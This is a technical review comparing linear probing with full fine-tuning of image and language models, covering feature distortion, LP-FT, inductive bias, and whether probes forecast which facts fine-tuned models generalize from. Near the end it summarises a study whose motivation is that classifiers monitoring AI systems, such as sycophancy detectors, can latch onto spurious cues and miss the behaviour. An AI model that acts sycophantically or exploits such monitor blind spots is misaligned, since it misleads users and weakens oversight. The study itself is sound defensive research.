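Here s measures how much the new inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true function's weight vector. θ is the largest angle between the input directions the features respond to and those the training data leaves out. Its cosine was 0.71 in the example, where the feature responded equally to x1 and x2. φ measures how wrong the starting head v₀ is, with φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|.

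With perfect features (ε = 0), the right-hand side is positive as long as the starting head is wrong and the features respond to something outside the training data. Full fine-tuning then always has some error on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, while linear probing has none. As the features approach perfection, the ratio of probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's goes to zero.

If ε is larger than the first term in the brackets, the bound is negative and the theorem is uninformative. This is a real limit, because errors in the features and errors from fine-tuning can cancel. Suppose the base model's feature in the example responds too weakly to x1, so that B = (0.5, 1). A head fitted first has to be 2 to compensate for this on the training data, which makes the output for (0, 1) equal to 2, twice the correct value. Full fine-tuning from a head of 0.1 instead corrects the feature by strengthening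 its response to x1, and the output for (0, 1) ends at 0.94.

The theory's support for LP-FT is even narrower. Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT avoids OOD error when the features are perfect, but probing alone would be enough in that case, and they call the result a first cut. For imperfect features, they could not find an upper bound on LP-FT's error, but they did prove, under mild conditions, that full fine-tuning beats probing on in-distribution data because it can adjust the features to fit.

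### The image experiments

To test the theory on real networks, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned image models on six datasets and tested them on ten others that differed in some way. The base models were pretrained with methods that were strong at the time, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. LP-FT took about as much computation as full fine-tuning, because fitting a head takes little. The table compares LP-FT with the averages given earlier and adds results from three of the individual tests.

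| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, average of six | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Unfamiliar, average of ten | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photos, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

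Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar datasets, but most of the average gap comes from three of them, where it led by 18 to 24 points. On four of the other five, it led by less than five points. LP-FT had the highest accuracy, or was within the margin of error of the highest, on all ten.

On STL, LP-FT beat linear probing by 5.6 points, which shows why it can outperform either of its stages alone. The base model's features already supported a decent classifier, and some adjustment of the features from that starting point improved it.

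To check the explanation, Kumar and colleagues also chose fine-tuning's stopping point and learning rate using the unfamiliar test data. This gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage, but its accuracy still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing. On a dataset of animal photographs, they measured how far training moved each image's features. Full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, while LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009.

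The theory correctly predicts the order of these distances, but it fits their sizes less well. In the linear model, features outside the span of the training data don't move at all, but in the real network the unfamiliar images' features moved 89% as far as the familiar ones'. Real images overlap a great deal, so there is no clean split between changed and unchanged features. The distances also don't show whether the features moved along the old directions or away from them. LP-FT moved the features much less, which is better evidence that it preserved the old features than that distortion explains the whole gap in accuracy.

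### When probing loses

Probing beats full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data only when that data differs substantially from the training data and the pretrained features are good. CIFAR-10.1 doesn't differ enough, because its makers collected it in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, and full fine-tuning beat probing there by almost ten points. The other exception, ImageNetV2, also closely resembles the training data, and fine-tuning scored 71.5% on it, compared with 69.7% for probing.

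To test the second condition, Kumar and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with a weaker base model, pretrained with the earlier MoCo-v1 method. This time fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on both familiar images (96% against 92%) and unfamiliar ones (71% against 66%).

A probe score is therefore a reason to leave the features alone only if it is high in absolute terms. It should also be high on data unlike the fine-tuning set. With the feature B = (0.5, 1) again, a probe fitted to x1 alone would be perfect on the training data but wrong by a factor of two on x2.

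LP-FT also partly causes the result that the probe forecasts, because its head starts out as the probe and the output therefore depends on the probe's direction from the first step of full training. Ordinary fine-tuning of a classifier starts with a random head. Models fine-tuned to write text usually keep the output layer from pretraining, so they avoid the random head too. The theorem's φ may be small for them, but I know of nothing in Kumar and colleagues' experiments that would measure it.

 

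### Language models: smaller changes, mixed gains

The most direct test on a language model is in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024). They compared the methods on RoBERTa-base, using 13 text classification datasets. In one set of experiments, they trained on Amazon review sentiment and tested on three other sentiment datasets. They also tried LoRA, a common parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. The last column shows how far, on average, the features of Amazon reviews moved from those of the base model.

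| Method | Amazon (familiar) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 | Feature movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% | 19.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% | 2.3 |
| LoRA | 86.1% | 46.7% | 55.3% | 72.9% | 11.6 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2% | 43.4% | 48.8% | 72.3% | 2.2 |

LP-FT moved the features about an eighth as far as full fine-tuning did, but on unfamiliar data it scored only about one point higher on two datasets and slightly lower on the third. Most of the accuracies varied by one to three points between runs, so these differences are hard to tell from noise. Small feature movement wasn't enough for good generalization. Probing followed by LoRA moved the features as little as LP-FT did, yet scored below full fine-tuning on all three unfamiliar datasets. Plain LoRA moved the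 features much further and did best on two of the three datasets.

Probing alone came last or nearly last everywhere, including on unfamiliar data, which is the reverse of the image results. The likely reason is that RoBERTa's frozen features were not good enough for these tasks. On RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, probing reached 57.7%, not far above chance, while full fine-tuning reached 74.7% and LP-FT 76.8%. A low score from a probe on the last layer clearly did not mean that fine-tuning would fail. (The information may have been in an earlier layer, or training may have built something new.)

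Tomihari and Sato also measured how well the features separate the classes, using Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares variation between classes with variation within them. Full fine-tuning raised the ratio from 1.30 to 3.74 on Amazon reviews, but by only 5% to 34% on the other three datasets. LP-FT raised it to 3.00 on Amazon and by 13% to 20% elsewhere. This pattern resembles the worked example, in which the feature grew only where there was training data. A higher ratio doesn't prove amplification, since a new direction would raise it too.

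Kumar and colleagues explain the small feature movement by noting that a fitted head leaves little error to correct. Tomihari and Sato add that a larger head needs less feature movement to correct the same error. In the formula for ΔB, a step changes the features in proportion to v, and the output changes by v times that amount, or in proportion to v². Doubling the head's weights therefore doubles the change in the features but quadruples the change in the output, so correcting a given error takes half as much feature movement. Probing makes the head very large. On Amazon reviews, its norm (the overall size of its weights) rose from about 1 to 120. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled heads before fine-tuning, larger heads led to smaller feature changes in almost every case.

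Probe scores don't reflect this kind of amplification, because the head's response grows while the features stay roughly the same.

This analysis treats fine-tuning as a linear correction to the base model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) justifies this approximation when training stays close to the pretrained weights. A related fixed-feature theory in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) predicts some systematic mistakes of fine-tuned language models.

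### When changing the features does little harm, or helps

Accuracy can fall after fine-tuning without the features getting worse. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that could recognize many classes and fine-tuned them on about half of those classes in a new style of image. Accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell sharply, in one case from about 23% to 3%.

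To examine the features separately from the head, they averaged the features of held-out images in each class and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. The fine-tuned features were better than the original ones by this measure, even for the absent classes. The accuracy loss came from the head, which now scored the trained classes consistently too high. Adding one constant to the scores of all the absent classes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

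The formula for ΔB u allows for this, even though it looks like the opposite of distortion. An image of an absent class in the new style overlaps with the training images, so x·u is not zero and the image's features change too. Mai and colleagues derive a similar result for their networks, in which a training step affects an absent-class image mainly through the training images most like it. If the network learns from those images how to handle the new style, the benefit carries over to the absent class. The result held even when the trained classes were animals and the absent ones vehicles, though with the Adam optimizer it needed a small learning rate and little weight decay.

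Features can also change too little. They move in proportion to the error, so they barely change if the head already fits the training data perfectly. For base models whose features are not ideal for the new task, *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) recommends stopping the head's training before it converges. In one of its examples, a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on STL did better with a partly trained head than with either a fully trained head or a random one.

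Fitting the head first may not protect the model enough when data is scarce. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole vision model on a small target dataset often notably degrades its performance, even with LP-FT.

### When the task needs a feature the base model lacks

In Kumar and colleagues' proof, LP-FT works because the fitted head is already correct. If the task needs a feature that the base model lacks, no head on the old features can be correct. Boursier and Flammarion study this case in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Their target is a sum of several features, and pretraining has supplied all but one.

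In Boursier and Flammarion's network, each feature is a unit that outputs zero or a positive number. If the new task needs a feature that the pretrained network lacks, the missing unit's output therefore partly resembles the outputs of the others, and a head fitted to the old features compensates by giving each of them too much weight. With 20 old features of equal size at right angles to one another, each gets about 4% too much. Once full fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, these weights have to shrink, and the old features shift with them. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that training the head before full fine-tuning (LP-FT) only delays feature distortion.

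Their simulation used 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well for the first few passes through the data, then got worse on test data. To measure distortion, they refitted the output weights to the pretraining task and recorded the remaining error. This error ended up about as large after LP-FT as after full fine-tuning. Probing alone left the old features intact but could not learn the new one.

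Two other methods did much better, though they took longer. One trained the head much faster than the features, and the other penalized the features for moving from their pretrained values. All the methods except probing fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the difference in their results came from which of the many possible solutions each one reached.

Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse on their animal photographs, where LP-FT beat both a higher learning rate for the head and a penalty on moving the pretrained weights. The two results are compatible if the animal task needed few features that the base model lacked. They suggest that high probe scores on the old features do not guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve them. The forecast also needs to account for how much of the task those features leave unexplained, for example by measuring how far the best probe falls short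 of perfect accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

### Why the scale of the weights decides what training reuses

So far the base model has been fixed and the head has varied. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights from which pretraining starts also affect fine-tuning, even when two base models compute the same function.

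The analysis uses diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own path to the output. Each path multiplies the feature by a first-layer weight w and then by a second-layer weight v, so the feature's coefficient in the output is β = v·w. The full model has a positive and a negative copy of every path, so coefficients can have either sign. After pretraining, the experimenter keeps the first layer, adjusted so that the positive and negative copies cancel, and resets every second-layer weight to the same value γ.

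Three numbers, γ, c and λ, then determine what fine-tuning does. The overall size of the weights at the start of pretraining is c, and λ describes how that size is split between the layers, from −1 (all in the second layer) to 1 (all in the first).

When a fine-tuning set is too small to determine the coefficients, many solutions fit it perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that training picks the one with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty on each feature depends on

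√κ = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²

and β is the coefficient from pretraining. The larger √κ is, the cheaper it is to use that feature. As an illustration, take c = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0. Giving a feature a coefficient of 1 in fine-tuning then costs about 0.23 if pretraining also gave it a coefficient of 1, and about 2.95 if pretraining never used it. Fine-tuning will strongly prefer the old feature. With c = 1,000, the two costs are practically identical, and the preference is gone. The same happens as λ approaches −1, because the term containing β vanishes.

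The theory distinguishes four regimes:

| Starting weights | Total penalty | Effect on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer dominant in pretraining, small new head | Sum of \|coefficient\| | Picks a few features, whether or not pretraining used them |
| Small weights, first layer dominant | Sum of coefficient² / \|pretrained coefficient\| | Reuses pretrained features with little adaptation |
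| Very large weights or a very large new head | Sum of coefficient² | Spreads over many features, whether or not pretraining used them |
| Small weights, intermediate balance, small new head | Between the first two | Reuses pretrained features and selects among them |

Anguita and colleagues prove that increasing either reuse or selection eventually reduces the other, so no setting gives the full benefit of both. Strong reuse generalizes better when fine-tuning needs all the pretrained features. If it needs only a tenth of them, a more selective network generalizes better, even though it depends less on pretraining.

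In this theory, a large new head keeps the features from changing, as it did in Tomihari and Sato's experiments, but it also removes the preference for pretrained features. The theory and the experiments probably differ because γ is the same for every feature, whereas probing makes the head large only on the features that fit the task.

The result weakens the case for forecasts based on probe accuracy. Without noise, a probe on the first layer could read every feature perfectly as long as the feature's weight is not exactly zero, even if pretraining never used that feature. Two networks could therefore have identical probe scores and identical pretrained functions, yet one would reuse its features during fine-tuning while the other learned them from scratch. The networks differ in the size of their activations, which probe accuracy does not measure. In a real model, other features add noise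 to the same activations, so a weakly represented feature would also be harder to read, and probe accuracy might regain some predictive value. The theory also gives a reason to compare base models that differ only in the random seed used for pretraining, as a study of 278 such runs does.

A diagonal network can't rotate a feature or build a new direction, because each feature has its own path. Relearning in this network means choosing features without regard to pretraining. Anguita and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on ResNet-18, an image classifier, which they pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two, using 50 random splits. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while starting with larger weights in all layers reduced it. Smaller weights in the head helped at intermediate amounts of data.

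In the settings that the theory favors, the activations also varied along fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and the pretrained network already used most of the dimensions that remained. This comes closer to showing reuse than any accuracy figure does, although a network could keep using the same dimensions without preserving the direction of a particular feature. Accuracy did not always follow the order the theory predicted from one scale to the next, and the experiments did not control how many features the two tasks shared.

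## New facts built on linearly readable relations

In the theory of Anguita and colleagues, a probe can read a feature perfectly from a base model even though fine-tuning will not reuse that feature. Experiments on current language models have given more support to probe accuracy as a forecast. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) found that a frozen linear probe predicted quite accurately which new facts a model could generalize from, across eleven models and 70 kinds of fact.

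Suppose a model knows that Paris is in Europe. Experimenters train it to connect Paris and other European places with the word "crab", and Asian places with "zebra", without saying that the words stand for continents. Then they ask it about Munich, which did not appear in this training. If the model answers "crab", it has built on something it already knew, because nothing in the new data connects Munich with that word.

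A fact of this kind has a subject (Paris), a relation (which continent a place is in) and an answer (Europe). Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if a model can generalize from it in this way, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in the task at hand. They hypothesized that active facts are the ones that are linearly readable in the model before fine-tuning.

### Facts that a model could recite but not use

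The hypothesis has a precedent in synthetic data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and pretrained small transformers only on their biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose biographies were also in the pretraining data.

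When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Larger models and longer training didn't help. With five differently worded biographies per person, accuracy rose to 41%, and when the sentences were also shuffled, it reached 96.6%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained classifiers to predict a person's employer from the activations at successive points in the biography. The classifiers were only nearly linear, because the method also allowed a small adjustment to the model's input layer. In models that had seen one biography per person, accuracy stayed around 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. These models had apparently learned to continue from the earlier sentences, which a question containing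 only the person's name doesn't supply. In models that had seen five varied biographies, the classifiers could predict the employer before the text had stated any of the six facts.

A second probe took only the person's name as input. Across the pretraining sets, its accuracy closely tracked accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. Adding 100,000 other people with varied biographies, while leaving the tested group's biographies unchanged, raised question accuracy on the tested group from 4.4% to 86.8%. The probes could also recover more of that group's facts from their names.

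Later work makes the negative result look less general. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had models memorize invented pairs such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where "[X]" is a meaningless token. They then fine-tuned the models on half of the pairs, replacing the token with an ordinary phrase, such as a question about someone's mother. After one pass, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the right answer for 76% of the facts left out of fine-tuning. This may not contradict the earlier finding, since the models had memorized each answer right after the name, with no other facts in between. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves, for a very small model, that fine-tuning can enable recall of pretraining facts it never revisits if its examples cover enough of the ways pretraining expressed those facts.

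All of these experiments test whether fine-tuning can bring out a stored fact. Mehri and Schütze use real facts from ordinary pretraining, and their test requires an answer that no pretraining text contained.

### Random labels and held-out subjects

For each relation, Mehri and Schütze replace every answer with a different animal, drawn at random from a list of 179. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia "zebra", every subject whose answer was Europe now has the answer "crab". They leave out animals whose meaning is close to one of the relation's subjects or answers, so the model can't guess a label from the word itself.

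For each answer, they then fine-tune the model on at least four subjects, including Paris in the example, and keep at least one other, such as Munich, out of both fine-tuning and the probe.

The prompts present the labels as fiction so that the model doesn't learn a false claim about the world. They describe a novel in which each entry in a book has an emblem showing one animal. For example, the emblem of Paris shows the crab. Training uses four wordings of each fact, and the test uses a fifth. Full fine-tuning makes 20 passes through the data, so the model sees each new fact 80 times.

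By the end of training, every model had perfect accuracy on its training subjects for every relation. A model could have reached this accuracy by memorizing each pair separately, so only the held-out subjects can show whether it used the continents.

When the model answers for Munich, the only possible answers are the relation's own animals. The score is an average over the old answers, so Europe has the same weight as a continent with few places in the data, and a model gains little by always answering "crab".

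### Reading the continent before training

To score the relation in advance, Mehri and Schütze give the original model the prompt "Paris is located in" and record the activation at "Paris". Later words can't affect this activation, so the probe has to work with what the model computes from the name. (In some of the other relations, part of the prompt comes before the subject.)

An activation contains far more numbers than a small relation has training subjects, of which the minimum is 25. With so many numbers, a linear classifier could fit almost any labels. The probe therefore uses only 16 numbers per subject, which come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For each of the top 16 directions, the probe receives

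z_k = v_k·(h − μ) / σ_k

where h is the activation at "Paris", μ is the average activation, v_k is the k-th direction and σ_k is the standard deviation along it. The division puts all 16 numbers on the same scale. The probe then scores each continent from these 16 numbers and predicts the one with the highest score.

The layer also has to be chosen without giving the probe an unfair advantage. If the experimenters tried every layer and reported the best accuracy, the winner would owe some of its score to luck. Mehri and Schütze avoid this with nested cross-validation:

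1. They divide the training subjects into ten parts and set one aside, say the part that contains Paris.
2. They divide the other nine parts into five, and for each layer they fit probes on four of the five and test them on the fifth, until each has served as the test once. The layer with the best accuracy wins.
3. They fit a new probe at that layer on all nine parts and use it to predict the continent of Paris and the other subjects they set aside.
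4. They repeat this until every training subject has a prediction.

Paris therefore plays no role in fitting the probe that predicts its continent, or in choosing that probe's layer. The final score is the average accuracy over the continents, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common one. Mehri and Schütze call it pre-linearity. They compare it with two other measures:

| Measure | When | Subjects | A success in the example |
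|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | Before fine-tuning | Training subjects | The probe reads "Europe" from the activation at "Paris" |
| Recall | Before fine-tuning | Training subjects | The model completes "Paris is located in" with "Europe" and not another continent |
| Generalization | After fine-tuning | Held-out subjects | The model gives "crab" for Munich |

A probe limited to 16 directions may miss a feature that barely shifts the activations, because the feature can fall outside those directions even if a probe on the whole activation could read it perfectly. The score therefore partly reflects how prominent a feature is, not just whether it is present. In Anguita and colleagues' theory, the size of a feature's weights helps determine whether fine-tuning reuses it, so a restricted probe might give better forecasts than a full one. Mehri and Schütze fixed the number of directions in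 advance, which protects the result from cherry-picking but leaves this possibility untested.

### Results for 70 relations

Eleven of the 70 relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters, come from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). Another 53 come from the public dataset BEAR. Mehri and Schütze made the other six from a list of 300 towns, which they sorted by region, official language, latitude, longitude, elevation and population.

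The eleven models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and include both base models and models already trained further to act as assistants. Within each model, the correlation between pre-linearity and generalization across the relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. A linear fit to the probe scores would therefore account for 76% to 85% of the variation in generalization. The result doesn't seem to depend on starting from a base model, since the correlation was 0.87 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.90 for the assistant version.

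Lovering and colleagues found correlations of similar size in BERT, but their scores came from short fine-tuning runs. The frozen probe is a harder test of the forecast, and it covers more than three times as many cases.

The choice of labels made almost no difference to the correlation. Three runs of one model, each with new random labels and a new training seed, gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories gave correlations between 0.91 and 0.93. But these repetitions used the same relations and division of subjects, so they don't show how much the result would vary with a different selection of facts. The relations also overlap (all six town relations use the same list), so the 70 points probably provide somewhat less evidence than 70 independent ones would.

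Simpler properties of a relation could raise both pre-linearity and generalization. Mehri and Schütze measured four: recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. They predicted both scores from these properties and correlated the residuals. After controlling for all four, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82.

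The frequency control is probably the weakest of the four, because it counts mentions of "Paris" when the more relevant number is how often "Paris" and "Europe" occur in the same text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied how well a linear map captures a relation in the OLMo models. The map's quality correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appear together in the pretraining text, and at 0.66 with how often the subjects appear at all. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer OLMo model with a somewhat different measure and found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.46 for appearing together and 0.14 for subject frequency, the latter indistinguishable from zero.

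This omission doesn't necessarily undermine the result. If frequent pairing makes the continent linearly readable, and readability then helps the model generalize, pairing is the first step in the same explanation. Pairing would be a rival explanation only if it helped generalization in some other way.

### Why recall is a weaker guide

Recall also predicted generalization, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, but much of that correlation came from recall's overlap with pre-linearity. Among relations with equal probe scores, the correlation for recall fell to between 0.40 and 0.58. Among relations with equal recall, the correlation for pre-linearity was 0.79 to 0.86.

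A model can recall facts that a linear method can't read from its activations. Hernandez and colleagues approximated the step from a subject's activation to the model's answer with a matrix and a constant. They tested this approximation only on facts that the model answered correctly. For almost half of their 47 relations, it reproduced the model's answers more than 60% of the time. For others, including companies' chief executives, it mostly failed, so the model must compute those answers in a more complicated way.

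Rohweder and colleagues suggest what distinguishes the linear relations. In OLMo-3-7B, the same kind of approximation matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They could predict such differences without using the relation. For each subject, they estimated what the model was likely to output after a neutral prompt ("Paris is known for") and checked how highly this estimate ranked the model's answer to the real question. Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated with the quality of the linear approximation at 0.74. On this account, an answer is linearly readable largely because the subject's name alone already makes it more likely. That would also explain why a model can build on the answer, since the continent would be available whenever the model reads "Munich", even in a prompt about medallions.

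Where a fact is stored in the model may matter too. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) studied models that had memorized new facts in fine-tuning but couldn't combine them in reasoning. The facts were in early or late layers and didn't reach the middle layers, where the reasoning happens. Moving the relevant activations to those middle layers recovered much of the lost accuracy. A probe that uses whichever layer is most readable could give such a fact a high score even though the model can't reason with it.

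The comparison between pre-linearity and recall somewhat favours pre-linearity, because the probe learns from labelled examples of the relation, while recall depends on the model's response to one prompt. In the population relation, for example, the lowest band runs from 150 to 39,653 inhabitants. A model might have a good idea of a town's size without knowing where the bands begin and end. The probe can learn these boundaries from its examples, as can the model during fine-tuning. Recall would probably improve with several prompts, or with a few examples in each prompt, but it's hard to say by how much.

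### Wrong answers

The fine-tuned models' mistakes provide evidence about individual subjects. If a model answers "zebra" for Munich, and "zebra" stands for Asia, it has in effect put Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 mistakes this way and checked which of several sources would have given the same wrong answer. One source was the probe's three highest-ranked answers for the subject, and another was the original model's three highest-ranked answers when asked directly. When several sources matched a mistake, each received an equal share of the credit.

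Some matches would happen by chance, especially if a model overuses certain labels. As a baseline, Mehri and Schütze shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions it got wrong. This preserves how often each wrong label appears but breaks its connection with particular subjects.

| Source of the matching answer | Share of mistakes | Share after shuffling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's top three | 21.5% | 8.8% | 12.7 points |
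| Original model's top three | 11.5% | 7.3% | 4.2 points |

The probe exceeds chance by three times as much as recall does. When a model misplaces Munich, it is more likely to choose a continent that the probe also rated as plausible than one the original model would have given. But the probe's three answers together account for only about a fifth of the mistakes, so this tendency is not a good description of how the models fail.

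### Shared difficulty

The correlation may be high partly because the probe and the fine-tuned model have nearly the same task. Both receive subjects in groups and have to place new subjects in the right group. The probe doesn't use the meaning of the labels, so it would score exactly the same if its examples were labeled "crab" and "zebra" instead of "Europe" and "Asia". Anything that makes the groups hard to learn from a few examples will therefore lower both scores. This is an inference from the design of the experiment, and Mehri and Schütze do not discuss it.

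The elevation relation, for example, puts a town at 252 meters in one band and a town at 260 meters in the next. Almost any method will make mistakes near that boundary, whatever the model knows about the towns. Errors in the source data would have the same effect. The controls for the number of answers and subjects remove some of this shared difficulty, but they don't measure how blurred the groups are.

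*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that if training barely changes a network's features, the network behaves like a classifier on fixed features, and its test accuracy equals that of a probe on the last layer. Mehri and Schütze updated all the weights and did not measure how far the activations moved, so it's unclear how close their models came to this condition. If they were close, the forecast succeeded because fine-tuning, like the probe, mostly fit a classifier to existing features.

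The analysis of mistakes is also inconclusive, because its probe was trained on all of the subjects used in fine-tuning, while the original model's ranking used none of them. If those subjects included few places like Munich, that could cause both the probe and the fine-tuned model to misplace it.

The reported correlations all compare relations within one model, so an easy relation can raise both the probe score and generalization. A better test would compare models on the same relation. If models with higher probe scores for continents also generalized better on continents, the relation's difficulty couldn't explain it. Another test would use one model's probe to predict another model's generalization. If a probe on Phi-4-mini predicted Qwen3.8-27B's generalization as well as Qwen's own probe did, the score would mostly reflect the relation rather than how a particular model represents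 it.

Shared difficulty is not much of a problem if the goal is only to predict which relations a model will generalize from, because a probe that takes little compute would still give a useful forecast. It matters more for the explanation that fine-tuning builds on the structure the probe detects. I find that explanation plausible, mainly because the correlation remains high after the controls, but a correlation of 0.9 probably overstates the support for it.

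### Reuse, but not yet amplification

A model that answers "crab" for Munich must have used some similarity between Munich and the places in its training data. This is good evidence that it reused existing structure, but that structure might not be the continent, since European places also share languages, climates and histories. To separate these, the experimenters would need places where the features conflict, such as Cayenne, a French-speaking city in South America. A model might answer "crab" for Cayenne if it relied on language, but would not if it relied on the continent.

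Even if the model did rely on the continent, fine-tuning could have produced the result in two ways. It could leave the base model's directions for continents in place and teach the later layers to turn "Europe" into "crab", which would strengthen their effect on the output. Or it could build a new direction for "has a crab emblem" from whatever Paris and the other training subjects have in common, and Munich would probably fall on the right side of that direction too. Both would give the same generalization score, and a probe on the base model could predict that score equally well.

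Mehri and Schütze didn't track a direction through training or alter one, so their results can't distinguish the two routes. They could start by applying the original probe to the fine-tuned model, but with several continents, they would have to compare several directions rather than one. A causal test would change the representation, as Yang and Park (2026) did in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, and check whether the model still associates Munich with the crab.

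## Thirty-seven text features on which probes and fine-tuning partly disagree

Mehri and Schütze's results don't show which property of Munich a model used, and conflict examples would help to determine this. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, builds such examples for 37 features of text. It uses both linear probes and full fine-tuning, so it shows directly how often probes and fine-tuned models rely on the same feature.

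Suppose someone wants a classifier that separates code from prose, but all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. The classifier can get every training example right by detecting either code or Spanish. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code, which are absent from the training data, shows which one it learned. In the study, a language model fine-tuned on this data sorted the new passages by language.

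The author is mainly concerned with classifiers that monitor AI systems. A developer might train a classifier to catch sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of correcting them) on data where every sycophantic example involves a user who wants reassurance. The classifier may then learn to recognize those users and miss sycophancy toward everyone else.

### A grid of four kinds of passage

Two yes-or-no features give a two-by-two grid of passage types. The two types on one diagonal serve as training data, and the other two serve as test data.

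| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

Some features concern style (formal or casual, confident or hedged), structure (questions or statements, a story or an explanation) or content (such as lying, harmful advice and medical topics). For others, a program alters the text, for example by inserting the word "walnut" or the random string "xq7#Kp2v", or by replacing letters with digits throughout (leetspeak).

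Thirty-seven features form 666 pairs, and 663 of these could fill all four cells of a two-by-two grid. Each of the 663 can use either diagonal for training, which gives 1,326 contests. For example, Spanish prose against English code is one contest, and Spanish code against English prose is another.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each one for both features. The two classes share topics where possible. For the medical feature, a passage about reopening a blocked artery has a counterpart about reopening a clogged drain.

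The main experiments use Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The post calls it the base model, but Qwen's pretrained-only version is named Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the experiments probably started from a model that already had chat training. The author trained three kinds of classifier on each contest.

The fine-tuned classifier receives a passage, followed by a question about whether the passage belongs to category X or Y. Training updates all the weights to make the correct letter more likely. The passage probe uses the original model's activations, averaged over all the tokens in the passage, without the question. The answer-position probe uses the original model's activation at the last token of the question, just before the model answers.

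### One number per feature

The study measures results in log-odds. If a classifier gives label X a probability of p, the log-odds of X are ln(p / (1 − p)), in units called nats. Zero nats means even odds, 3 nats means about 20 to 1, and 5 nats means about 150 to 1.

In the contest between language and code, a classifier that follows language answers X for Spanish prose and Y for English code. The margin in favor of language is therefore

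margin = ½ (log-odds of X for Spanish prose + log-odds of Y for English code)

with each term averaged over the passages of that kind. If the two averages are 6 and 4 nats, language wins by 5. A negative margin would mean that code wins.

The author found that one number per feature, its strength s, predicts these margins fairly well:

margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. If language has a strength of 9, code 4 and hedging 1, language should beat code by 5 nats and hedging by 8, and code should beat hedging by 3. Only the differences matter, so adding 100 to every strength would not change these predictions. The author chose the strengths that best fit all the measured margins, separately for probes and for fine-tuning.

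To test the scores, the author left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted the winner of the missing pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs in fine-tuning and 96.5% in probing. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time in fine-tuning and 99.7% in probing. Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner at or barely above chance. Word counts predicted it about 67% of the time, as expected for features like language that change the vocabulary.

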